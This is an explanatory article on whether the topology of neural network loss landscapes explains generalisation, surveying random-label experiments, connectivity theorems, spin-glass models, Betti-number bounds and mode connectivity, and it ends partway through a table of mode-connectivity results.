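# Does the topology of the loss landscape explain why neural networks generalise?

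## What are a loss landscape, its topology and generalisation?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input such as an image and returns an output such as a label, and the weights determine which output each input produces. Training is a search for weights that make the outputs match a set of examples with correct answers. The loss landscape is the training loss, a measure of how badly the network does on those examples, as a function of all the weights. With two weights, one could draw it as a surface of hills and valleys, where height is the loss. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, so researchers study the surface through theorems and samples instead.

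Much of that study concerns generalisation, which is how well a network performs on data it was not trained on. Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026), whose *Landscaper* is a software package for analysing landscapes, say a large body of earlier work has shown that landscape geometry reflects how well a model generalises. A stronger claim is that the landscape's topology, roughly its number of pieces and holes, determines how well the model generalises.

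### Loss, error and the generalisation gap

Write w for the full list of weights, f_w for the function they produce, and (x_i, y_i) for the n training examples with their correct answers. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction, with lower scores for better ones. The training loss is the average score:

L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, point out that once the data and the network's architecture are fixed, this average loss depends only on the weights. Changing the labels y_i changes the landscape, even for the same network. Training usually moves downhill on the landscape by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step.

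The test loss is the same average over examples held back from training. For classifiers, researchers also measure the error, which is the share of examples given the wrong label. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) define the generalisation gap as the absolute difference between the probability of misclassifying a fresh example and the error on the training sample. That probability can't be measured directly in practice, so researchers estimate it with the error on the test set. A small gap indicates good performance only if the training error is also low. For example, a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong about 90% of the time on both training and new data, so its gap is about zero.

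A network is over-parameterised when it has more weights than it needs to fit the training data exactly. The weight settings that do fit it exactly make up the zero-loss set. (The term is slightly loose for classifiers. Cross-entropy, their usual loss, approaches zero without reaching it.)

### The puzzle of random labels

Classical statistics gives reasons to expect such networks to generalise poorly. Its bounds on the gap between training error and true error depend on the capacity of a class of models, which measures how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. If capacity is small relative to the number of examples, the two errors stay close for every model in the class at once, so a low training error is good evidence of a low true error. If capacity is large, the bounds no longer guarantee this, and the classical intuition is that the model will overfit, memorising its training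 examples and failing on others.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether successful image classifiers might have a small capacity in practice, however many weights they have. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all small and sorted into ten classes. They replaced the training labels with random ones and trained standard networks on the result without changing the training settings. The networks below were trained without explicit regularisation, the usual methods for reducing overfitting.

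| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, real labels | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

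Random labels leave nothing to learn, so accuracy on new images must be near 10%. If these networks had low capacity, their accuracy would also have been poor on the training images. Instead, they fit the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, this also rules out the reply that SGD can reach only a small, simple part of what the architecture could express, because the part it can reach is rich enough to memorise noise. Explicit regularisation does not explain the generalisation either. Adding random cropping of images and a penalty on large weights raised the small Inception network's accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05% on real labels, a modest gain for a network that already generalised.

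Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples that have d input numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, 102,352 weights are enough. The theorem also applies to the training and test images together, with correct labels on the training images and wrong ones on the test images. A network with 122,352 weights can therefore classify every training image correctly and every test image wrongly. Many bad solutions with zero training error exist, and the puzzle is why training so seldom ends at one when the labels are real.

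Researchers disagree about how strange this is. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that much of the behaviour also occurs outside deep learning, and that frameworks several decades old can explain it formally. Its main idea is a soft inductive bias, which is a preference for some solutions over others that rules none of them out. The 2016 experiments support the claim that the behaviour is not unique to deep learning, since a kernel method, a far simpler kind of model, fitted a set of handwritten digits exactly and still had a test error of only 1.2%. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) separates cases where exact fitting is benign from tempered cases, where it clearly hurts predictions, and catastrophic ones, where predictions on new data are wrong everywhere. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to many of the newer explanations, which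 say that training prefers simple solutions, because they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of a single model with good generalisation.

An explanation based on the loss landscape would have to account for the gap between 85.75% and 9.78% test accuracy. Both runs used the same architecture and the same space of possible weights, so the gap must come from the labels, through either the surface they produce or the place on it where training stops. Since SGD minimised the training loss in both runs, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the reasons why training is easy must differ from the cause of generalisation. This is a serious difficulty for topological explanations, because much of the work on landscape topology is about whether descent can get stuck.

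### Topological and geometric properties

A homeomorphism is a continuous map from one shape to another with a continuous inverse. Stretching and bending are homeomorphisms, but cutting and gluing are not. Every homeomorphism preserves a shape's topological properties. Geometric properties depend on distances, angles, curvature or volume, so a homeomorphism can change them.

Stretching a flat rubber washer into a long thin oval changes its width, its area and the curvature of its edges, but leaves it in one piece with one hole. Betti numbers count such features. The zeroth, b₀, is the number of connected components, which are pieces where a path can join any two points without leaving the shape. The next, b₁, counts independent loops that cannot shrink to a point inside the shape, b₂ counts enclosed cavities, and the sequence continues into higher dimensions. The washer has b₀ = 1 and b₁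 = 1 both before and after stretching. Cutting through the band in one place reduces b₁ to 0, and a second cut elsewhere raises b₀ to 2.

Topology can be applied to a loss landscape through its sublevel sets. The sublevel set at level c contains every weight setting w with L(w) ≤ c. If the landscape were flooded to height c, this set would be the ground under water. On a smooth surface with isolated flat spots and bounded pools, the topology of the flooded ground changes only when the water rises past a flat spot. With two weights, a new pool appears at a minimum. At a pass, either two pools join or one pool closes into a ring around an island. At a peak, an island disappears under the water. With more weights, there are more kinds of pass, which can create or fill holes of higher dimension.

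Chen and colleagues use a related distinction, between local structure (curvature, sharpness, the shape of a basin) and global structure (connections between basins, the heights of barriers, large-scale topology). The two distinctions overlap but differ. For example, a barrier's height is global, but it is measured on the loss scale, and whether it counts as topological depends on which deformations one allows.

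### A landscape with one weight

Suppose a network has a single weight. From left to right, its loss curve falls to a minimum at height 0, rises to a ridge at height 3, falls to a second minimum at height 1, and then rises without limit. We can raise the level c from below and count the pieces of the sublevel set.

| Level c | Sublevel set | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Empty | 0 |
| From 0 up to, not including, 1 | One interval around the lower minimum | 1 |
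| From 1 up to, not including, 3 | Two separate intervals, one around each minimum | 2 |
| 3 and above | One interval containing both minima | 1 |

(At c = 0 the interval is a single point, and so is the newly formed piece at c = 1.)

Each piece gets a bar that begins at the level where the piece appears. When two pieces meet, by convention the bar that began at the higher level ends and the other continues. The piece around the upper minimum appears at 1 and merges at 3, so its bar is [1, 3), where the round bracket excludes 3. The piece around the lower minimum appears at 0 and its bar continues after the merge without ending, so its bar is [0, ∞). The number of bars that contain a given level is the number of pieces the table lists for that level. Both bars contain 2, and only [0, ∞) contains 0.5 or 4.

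*Loss Barcode* (Barannikov, Voronkova and colleagues, 2020) defines the bars using paths from each minimum to points of lower loss. Each path has a highest loss, and the smallest of these maxima, minus the loss at the minimum, is the barrier. This is the length of the bar. From the upper minimum, every such path crosses the ridge, so the smallest maximum is 3 and the barrier is 3 − 1 = 2. No point has lower loss than the lower minimum, so its bar is endless. The same definition works with millions of weights, although researchers can then only estimate the bars.

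Stretching the horizontal axis by a factor s divides the second derivative of the curve, its curvature at a minimum, by s². Suppose the curvature is 8 at the lower minimum and 2 at the upper one, so the lower minimum is sharper. Stretching only the lower minimum's side of the ridge by a factor of 4 reduces its curvature to 8/16 = 0.5, which makes it the flatter of the two. The stretch doesn't change any heights or the order of valley, ridge and valley, so the table and both bars stay the same. For this reason, Barannikov and colleagues call the bars reparameterisation-invariant, meaning that changing the coordinates used for the weights does not affect them.

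Stretching the loss curve vertically does change the bars. Doubling the loss everywhere, for example, makes them [0, ∞) and [2, 6). So deforming weight space leaves the bars unchanged if each point keeps its loss value, but their lengths depend on the units of loss. The bars also do not determine the test loss, which is a second curve over the same axis and can be lower at either minimum without changing them.

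### Different weights, same function

Real landscapes differ from this curve in an important respect, which is that many weight settings produce the same function. The standard case is a network of ReLU neurons. Each takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe two changes to the weights that leave the function of such a network alone:

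- Permutation: reorder the neurons within a hidden layer (one between input and output), moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and its bias along with it.
- Rescaling: multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number c, and divide its outgoing weights by c.

Rescaling leaves a network's output unchanged because doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, and halving the outgoing weight cancels the doubling. A network with one ReLU neuron, incoming weight u, outgoing weight v and no bias computes v · max(0, u·x). With u = 1 and v = 6, it outputs 6x for positive x and 0 otherwise. Every other pair of positive weights with u·v = 6, such as u = 2 and v = 3, gives the same outputs. These pairs form an unbroken curve along which the training loss and the test loss are both constant.

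*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that continuous symmetries such as rescaling enlarge a single minimum into a connected set, while discrete ones such as permutation make copies of it elsewhere. The one-layer network in the table of random-label results has 512 hidden neurons, which can be arranged in 512! orders, more than 10 to the power 1,166. Rescaling gives the same network 512 directions of constant loss, one for each hidden neuron, out of 1,209,866 dimensions. The permuted copies may still lie in the same component of a sublevel set, since a low-loss path between two of them could pass through networks that compute other functions.

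Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that permutations, positive rescalings and their combinations are the only symmetries that act on the whole of weight space, at least among quasianalytic maps, a broad class of very smooth ones. Particular weight settings can still have extra local freedom, which Grigsby and colleagues call hidden symmetry. For example, a neuron whose weighted sum is negative for every possible input always outputs zero, and small changes to its incoming weights don't change the network's output. In experiments on randomly initialised networks, Grigsby and colleagues estimated that the probability of hidden symmetry rises towards 1 as networks get deeper, and falls towards 0 as the layers and the input get wider together.

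### Four things called topology

The word "topology" has at least four meanings in writing on neural networks, and evidence about one is often irrelevant to another.

The topology of the loss surface means, as in the one-weight example, the pieces and holes of its sublevel sets and the levels at which they appear and merge.

The topology of weight space concerns the weights without the loss. The whole space is connected and has no holes, but the sets of weights linked by a symmetry can have more structure. For example, *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) studies the set of all weights that rescaling can reach from a given starting point. Other work on the topology of weight space treats the weights SGD visits during training as a cloud of points and measures the cloud's shape, for instance by its persistent homology dimension, a kind of fractal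 dimension.

Engineers also use "topology" to mean a network's wiring, the pattern of connections between its neurons. The graph of a fully connected network has b₁ = 1 − (number of neurons) + (number of connections). A small network with layers of 3, 4, 2 and 1 neurons has 10 neurons and 22 connections, so b₁ = 13. Training doesn't change this number, whether the labels are real or random. Ballester and colleagues note that many networks share such counts but perform differently.

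Finally, the data also has a topology. The images of one class may form several separate clusters in the space of all possible inputs, or a cluster with a hole in it. A perfect classifier would have to divide the inputs into regions with the same Betti numbers as the classes, which Ballester and colleagues take as a reason to study those regions when asking how well a network generalises. The holes in these regions are in the space of inputs, so a network can have a decision region with three holes even if the sublevel sets of its loss surface have none.

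The claim that topology determines how well a network generalises is about the loss surface and weight space, including the paths training takes through weight space. The network's wiring and data matter to this claim only because they shape the loss landscape.

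## When is a network proved to have no bad valleys?

In the one-weight landscape, a descent that starts just to the right of the ridge ends at height 1 instead of reaching the minimum at height 0. For any level between 1 and 3, the right-hand piece of the sublevel set contains no point with a loss below 1. Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, calls such a piece a bad local valley, defined as a connected component of the set of weights with loss below some level, in which the loss cannot get arbitrarily close to the network's lowest possible loss. Several theorems give conditions under which a network has no such valleys, often by showing that every sublevel set is connected.

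### What connected sublevel sets rule out

*Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* (Freeman and Bruna, 2016) gives the basic argument that if every sublevel set is connected, no strict local minimum has a higher loss than the global minimum. Suppose there were such a local minimum A, with loss λ, and let B be the global minimum. Both belong to the sublevel set at λ, so some path joins them without the loss ever exceeding λ. But A is strict, which means that all other points near it have a loss above λ, and the path has to pass through some of these points to leave A. So A cannot exist.

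A network can have disconnected sublevel sets and still have no bad valleys. Suppose a network has one hidden neuron without a ReLU, so that its prediction is u·v·x, and is trained on one example with input 1 and answer 6. The squared loss is (uv − 6)², which is zero on the hyperbola uv = 6. This hyperbola has two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Any path between them must cross uv = 0, where the loss is 36, so the sublevel set is in two pieces at every level below 36. Neither piece is a bad valley, because the loss reaches zero in both. Weights on either branch also give the same function, 6x, so the disconnection doesn't affect predictions.

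A second hidden neuron removes the disconnection. The loss is now (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ − 6)², which is zero for every t when u = (cos t, sin t) and v = (6 cos t, 6 sin t). As t goes from 0 to π, both vectors rotate half a turn from u = (1, 0) and v = (6, 0), and every sign flips while the loss stays at zero. Theorems about width generalise this effect, in which spare neurons provide a path around a barrier.

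A connected landscape does not guarantee that training succeeds. Nguyen's reasons are that there may be saddle points and that, in the worst case, gradient descent can get stuck forever from a bad starting point. Gradient descent may not follow a path that never goes uphill, even where one exists. If it does, it reaches a low training loss, which does not measure how well the network performs on new data.

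### Linear networks and one hidden layer of ReLUs

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices, with no ReLUs between them. It can only compute linear functions, but its loss is non-convex, as in the example with u and v. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proved that with squared loss, every local minimum of such a network is a global minimum, for any depth and any layer widths. The theorem has mild conditions on the data: there are no more outputs than inputs, two matrices built from the data have full rank, and a third has distinct eigenvalues. With two or more hidden layers, the loss also has saddle points where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, so the curvature there can't be used to find a way down.

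Freeman and Bruna proved that the sublevel sets of deep linear networks are connected if every hidden layer is wider than the smaller of the input and output layers. In the example with u and v, the input and output layers both have size 1, so the hidden layer needs at least two neurons to meet this condition. Their proof also covers ℓ2 regularisation (a penalty on the squared weights), but only for networks with two weight matrices. They remarked that regularisation drastically changes the topology, which they saw as a sign of a mismatch between having no poor local minima and having a low generalisation error.

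Connectedness is not guaranteed for ReLU networks. In Freeman and Bruna's counterexample, the inputs have two coordinates and come from two clusters, and a network with two hidden neurons can reach an arbitrarily small error if the clusters are tight enough. Swapping the two neurons gives an equally good network. The swap reverses the sign of the determinant of the two-by-two matrix of incoming weights, so every path between the two networks passes through a matrix with determinant zero. At that point, both neurons depend on the same combination of inputs, and the error is at least 1/2.

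Their positive theorem is about one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, with limits on the incoming weights and a penalty on the outgoing ones. It concerns the population risk, the expected loss over the distribution the data come from, plus the penalty. Any two weight settings with risk at most λ can reach each other along a path where the risk stays below the larger of λ and a number ε. The size of ε depends on how well a few neurons can do the task alone, and on how little the risk rises when the network is compressed to free those neurons. As m grows, ε shrinks at least as fast as a constant times m^(−1/p), where p is the number of inputs. This is a slow guarantee. Halving m^(−1/p) takes 1,024 times as many neurons with 10 inputs, and more than 10 to the power 708 times as many with the 2,352 inputs of a cropped CIFAR-10 image. (The true gap may shrink much faster.)

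The theorem uses the population risk, but it does not explain generalisation. It starts from two networks that already have a low population risk and joins them, without showing that training on a finite sample finds either. Freeman and Bruna called this a big limitation of their theory.

### How wide the network must be

Nguyen's 2019 theorems are about the training loss itself. They apply to fully connected networks of any depth, any loss that is convex in the predictions (including squared loss and cross-entropy), and any N training examples with distinct inputs. The strongest versions need an activation that is strictly increasing and takes every real value, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive slope instead of replacing them with zero. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) lowered one of the width requirements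 from 2N to N + 1.

| Activation | Width condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | One hidden layer has at least N neurons, and the layers after it narrow strictly towards the output | No bad valleys |
| Leaky ReLU | The first hidden layer has at least 2N neurons (2019) or N + 1 (2021), and the layers after it narrow strictly | Every sublevel set is connected |
| ReLU | Every hidden layer has at least N neurons | No bad valleys |
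| ReLU | Every hidden layer has at least 2N neurons | Every sublevel set is connected |

For one hidden layer of N + 1 leaky ReLU neurons, the 2021 proof is short. It needs to show that any two weight settings A and B with loss at most c can be joined by a path on which the loss never exceeds c.

1. Write each neuron's outputs on the N training examples as a column of N numbers. The predictions are weighted sums of these columns, and the weights are the neurons' outgoing weights. Adjust A along a path of constant loss until N of its columns are linearly independent, and do the same for B.
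2. There are N + 1 columns but only N dimensions, so some column of A is a weighted sum of others. Shift that neuron's outgoing weights gradually onto those others, in the right proportions. The predictions stay the same, and the neuron ends up idle, with outgoing weights of zero.
3. The idle neuron's incoming weights no longer affect the loss. Turn it into a copy of neuron 1, and move neuron 1's outgoing weights over to the copy. Now neuron 1 is idle, so its incoming weights can move to their values in B.
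4. Repeat this for the other neurons until the hidden layers of A and B match. If B's first N columns are the independent ones, there is always a spare neuron among those not yet matched.
5. Only the outgoing weights still differ. The predictions are linear in these weights and the loss is convex in the predictions, so on the straight line between the two settings the loss never exceeds the higher of its values at the two ends, which is at most c.

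The spare neuron works like the empty square in a sliding-tile puzzle. Deeper networks need a longer version of step 5.

These conditions are much stricter than over-parameterisation, because they require more neurons than training examples, not just more weights. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the hidden layer needs 50,001 neurons, which means about 118 million weights. Zhang and colleagues' network with one hidden layer fitted almost all of its random labels with only 512 neurons. The theorems don't apply to that network, so they leave open whether its landscape has bad valleys.

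The conditions do not depend on the labels either. A network that meets them has connected sublevel sets for both real and random labels, so this property cannot explain the difference in test accuracy between the two. It also cannot distinguish good solutions from bad ones on the same labels. If no two images are identical, a network with 60,000 leaky ReLU neurons in its hidden layer, like the network in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, can classify every training image correctly and every test image wrongly. With different weights, it can classify all the images correctly. By the 2021 theorem, both solutions can lie in the same connected component of the sublevel set at any level above zero.

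Nguyen proved that one hidden layer of N neurons, one fewer than the N + 1 known to work, can be too narrow. The proof uses the same determinant argument as the two-neuron counterexample. It needs as many linearly independent label vectors as there are hidden neurons, so the network must have at least as many outputs as hidden neurons. With ten classes, the proof therefore covers hidden layers of at most ten neurons and leaves open whether widths from 11 to N are enough.

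Later work avoids tying the width to the number of examples, usually in exchange for a weaker conclusion:

- *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) assumes that some minimal width allows a perfect fit, and that the fit is unique apart from reordering the neurons. According to *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), one extra neuron per layer then turns the separate minima into a single connected set. This is about the zero-loss set, and not about sublevel sets at higher levels.
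- *Do We Really Need Permutations?* also describes a 2025 result by Kim and colleagues for regularised networks with one hidden layer, whose set of optimal solutions becomes connected above a threshold width. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) gives an explicit description of such a set in a simple ReLU case and proves that it is connected.
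- *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) bounds how far the regularised risk must rise on a path between any two points of a sublevel set. Its bound needs no width threshold based on sample size, but it permits a small rise where Nguyen's theorems permit none. The paper adds that its paths need not be ones that training would follow.

*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) reviews this literature and notes that such results do not generally guarantee low loss on the straight line between two trained networks.

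### The zero-loss set as a manifold

*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) addresses a different question, the shape of the zero-loss set. Suppose a network with n weights and one output is trained on d examples with distinct inputs, where n is greater than d. If the activation is smooth and the loss is squared error, then the zero-loss set is a smooth manifold (a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional analogue) of dimension n − d, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels. This set may be empty.

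Each example imposes one equation, f_w(x_i) = y_i, and each independent equation removes one dimension from the zero-loss set. In the example with u and v, two weights and one equation leave a curve, the hyperbola. If the correct answer were 0 instead of 6, the zero-loss set would be uv = 0, two lines that do not form a manifold because they cross. Changing the answer to 0.001 turns the cross back into a hyperbola. Sard's theorem, a standard result about smooth maps, shows that a tiny change to the answers is always enough to make the zero-loss set a manifold.

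Cooper guaranteed that the set is not empty by assuming a feedforward network with at least d neurons in its last hidden layer and a smoothed version of ReLU as its activation. According to Cooper, the Hessian at a minimum in this set has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero eigenvalues if the d equations are independent there. At u = 2 and v = 3, for example, the curvature is 26 across the hyperbola and 0 along it.

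The theorem doesn't give the number of pieces, and the hyperbola has the predicted dimension but is disconnected. The dimension depends only on the number of weights, examples and outputs, so it is the same for real and random labels. With ten outputs per image, it is n − 10d, which means a smooth version of the 512-neuron network would have a zero-loss set of dimension 709,866, if it has one at all. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) argues that studying the overall geometry of the global minima is not enough, since most of them do not generalise well, and proposes studying the ones that do as a separate set.

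### Networks that do have bad minima

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found bad minima even in a very simple setting. A network of n ReLU neurons is trained to match a target network of k ReLU neurons on inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. Each network adds up the outputs of its neurons, and the target's weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. When n = k, a perfect match exists, but they proved that there are also spurious local minima (ones that are not global) for every k from 6 to 20. They proved the same with one extra neuron (n = k + 1) for k = 8 and for k from 10 to 19.

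Their proof is computer-assisted. They ran gradient descent until it stopped at a point with a loss well above zero, then verified, in arithmetic with guaranteed precision, that the slope there was almost zero and the surface curved upwards in every direction. Together with a bound on the third derivatives, this shows that a true local minimum lies very close by.

They also ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each pair of sizes up to 20. With n = k, it often got trapped, and more often as the networks grew. One extra neuron made this much rarer, and with two or more they never saw it. This supports the idea that a little over-parameterisation helps in practice, even at widths far below those Nguyen's theorems require.

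These minima don't contradict those theorems. The loss here is an average over the whole input distribution, so no finite width exceeds the number of examples. The networks' outgoing weights are also fixed, whereas the spare-neuron argument relies on adjusting them. Because this loss is the expected loss on new data, a network stuck in one of these minima does predict badly. But it predicts badly because it has failed to fit the target, whereas the random-label puzzle is about networks that have all fitted their training data.

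For any width of a network with one hidden layer, and for a large class of non-negative activations, one can choose a data distribution that produces spurious valleys whose loss is arbitrarily far above the global minimum. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna showed this in 2019, and *A topological description of loss surfaces based on Betti Numbers* (Bucarelli, D'Inverno and colleagues, 2024) summarises the result. The review *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) similarly reports that, in general, one can find arbitrarily bad examples for networks of finite size, but the landscape becomes simpler as the size increases.

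Suboptimal minima can exist even where every sublevel set is connected, provided they are not strict. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the hidden biases can be so negative that every hidden neuron outputs zero on every training example. The network then predicts the same constant for all of them. With squared loss, if that constant is the average target, no small change to the weights can lower the loss. This is therefore a local minimum, and it exists at any width. If there are at least 2N neurons, Nguyen's theorem implies that a path leads across this plateau and then down, but gradient descent doesn't move because the gradient is zero.

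### The spin-glass model

*The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) argued that the loss of a large ReLU network behaves like the energy of a spin glass, a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Physicists have studied this energy as a random function in many dimensions.

They began by writing the network's output as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input times the product of the weights along it, if all the ReLUs on the path are active, and nothing otherwise. To get from there to a spin glass they made these assumptions:

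- Every path has its own input, drawn independently from a normal distribution. In a real network, many paths share an input.
- All paths are active with the same probability, independently of the inputs.
- Most weights are redundant, so a network with far fewer distinct weights makes nearly the same predictions.
- The distinct weights are spread almost evenly over the connections.
- The average squared weight is fixed, which confines the weights to a sphere.
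- For the hinge loss, one of the two losses they considered, whether an example counts towards the loss is random and independent of the network's output.

Up to constants, the loss then becomes

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) · Σ X_{i₁…i_H} · w_{i₁} ⋯ w_{i_H}

where H is the number of weight layers, Λ measures the network's size, each index runs from 1 to Λ, and the X's are independent random numbers. Existing theorems about this function apply as Λ goes to infinity. They show that local minima, and saddle points with only a few downward directions, lie in a band of low loss just above the global minimum. The number of local minima outside the band falls exponentially with size. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that SGD ends up in this band, and that the minima there all have a low test error.

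Kawaguchi pointed out that the formula no longer contains the labels. The model assigns the same loss to a weight setting whatever the labels are, so it describes a network trained on real labels in the same way as one trained on random labels. The formula no longer contains the ReLU either.

The experiments in the 2014 paper are more informative about generalisation. Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of five widths on small images of handwritten digits. The test losses became more alike as the networks got wider, which fits the conjecture. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden neurons to 0.41 with 500. Some of this fall may arise because the training losses of wide networks vary less. Even so, it suggests that a lower training loss is a poor guide to which wide network performs best on new data.

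The model's topology also differs greatly from the one in Nguyen's theorems, in which wide networks have a single valley. The model has exponentially many minima, and the barrier between a typical one and the global minimum grows with the size of the network. Researchers have used both topologies to explain why training works, so successful training alone is weak evidence for either.

In *Open Problem* (2015), Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous acknowledged that their connection between neural networks and spin glasses relies on "a number of possibly unrealistic assumptions" and asked whether some could be dropped. They thought the experiments suggested that the connection might be real. Kawaguchi partly answered their question by discarding five of the seven assumptions in their 2015 list and weakening the other two, but his proof still treats the activity of each path as independent of the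 input, which reduces the expected output to that of a deep linear network. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach beyond ReLU but still described the original assumptions as very strong. By 2023, according to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, newer work had stopped trying to derive neural networks from spin glasses and instead used spin-glass-like functions as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent.

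### Upper bounds on Betti numbers

Connectedness concerns only b₀, the number of pieces. Bucarelli and colleagues bounded the sum of all the Betti numbers of a sublevel set. Their method uses Pfaffian functions, whose derivatives are polynomials in the variables and in a finite chain of such functions. For example, the derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh². A set defined by Pfaffian functions has a limited number of holes, just as a polynomial equation of a given degree has a limited number of isolated solutions. They showed that the squared-error and cross-entropy losses of tanh and sigmoid networks are Pfaffian, and derived the following bounds, in each of which one quantity varies and the others are held constant.

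| Quantity that grows | Upper bound on the sum of Betti numbers |
|---|---|
| Number of training examples N | κ^O(N²), for a constant κ above 2 |
| Width h, with two or more hidden layers | O(h²)^O(h²) |
| Width h, with one hidden layer | O(h)^O(h) |
| Number of layers L | 2^O(L²) · O(L²)^O(L) |

The table's bound for one hidden layer looks too small. The general theorem behind the table contains the factor 2^(ℓ(ℓ−1)/2), where ℓ is the length of the chain. For squared error and a linear output, ℓ is N times the number of hidden neurons h, so with N fixed this factor alone grows exponentially in h². The contrast between shallow and deep networks may therefore be weaker than it appears in the table.

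The bounds are also enormous. For a tanh network with one output, 512 hidden neurons and 50,000 training examples, ℓ is 25.6 million, and that factor alone has about 99 trillion digits. Bucarelli and colleagues say that the bounds are clearly not tight and should be read qualitatively. Even a qualitative reading is risky, because the bound can grow while the true number of pieces falls. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna proved that a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer and any continuous activation has no spurious valleys on a finite training set. Yet the upper bound for such networks keeps rising with width.

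Adding ℓ2 regularisation or skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, does not change the upper bounds. Bucarelli and colleagues infer at one point that skip connections do not alter the topology of the loss, but this doesn't follow, because two landscapes can have the same upper bound and different Betti numbers. They acknowledge that their theory has no matching lower bound and cannot account for the simpler landscapes that experiments have found in networks with skip connections.

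The example with u and v shows how much an upper bound can miss. Without a penalty, the sublevel sets of (uv − 6)² below level 36 are in two pieces. Adding 10(u² + v²) to the loss leaves a single minimum at u = v = 0, and every non-empty sublevel set is in one piece. Regularisation therefore simplifies the topology here, but the network at the only minimum outputs zero for every input.

Such a bound covers all of weight space, but training visits only a small part of it. Bucarelli and colleagues note that the loss may be much less complex there. The bound is also the same for every network with a given architecture and number of examples, whether the network generalises or has memorised random labels.

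## What follows from trained networks being joined by low-loss paths?

The theorems on connected sublevel sets mostly need more neurons than training examples, so they don't cover most networks trained in practice. Researchers test these networks experimentally by training two from different random starting weights, then searching for a path between them along which the training loss stays low. Such paths often exist, a finding called mode connectivity ("mode" here means a minimum that training finds).

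### Curved paths between separately trained networks

The straight line between two trained networks usually passes through high loss. In the earlier network that predicts u·v·x, with squared loss (uv − 6)², the weights (1, 6) and (6, 1) both have zero loss, but halfway between them, at (3.5, 3.5), uv is 12.25 and the loss is about 39. A path with one bend, at (2.25, 2.25), never has a loss above 0.88. The curve uv = 6 joins the same two points with zero loss all the way along.

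Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found a way to search for such bends in networks with millions of weights:

1. Train two networks from different random starting points, and hold their weights w₁ and w₂ fixed.
2. Choose a third set of weights θ as the bend. It defines either a chain of two straight segments, from w₁ to θ and from θ to w₂, or a smooth Bézier curve, φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂.
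3. Pick a random t between 0 and 1, compute the gradient of the training loss at φ(t), and use it to adjust θ.
4. Repeat until θ settles. This minimises the average loss along the path.

The table gives the highest training loss (which includes a penalty on large weights) and the highest test error measured on each path. VGG-16 is a standard image classifier, and ResNets are deep classifiers with skip connections. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

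| Network and data | The two endpoints | Straight line | Bézier curve | Chain with one bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040; 7.01% | 2.569; 90% | 0.040; 7.01% | 0.045; 7.28% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015; 5.74% | 2.613; 80% | 0.022; 6.24% | 0.047; 7.35% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.035; 4.56% | 2.203; 66.6% | 0.038; 4.83% | 0.037; 10.38% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080; 24.4% | 5.530; 98.83% | 0.098; 26.1% | 0.109; 26.12% |

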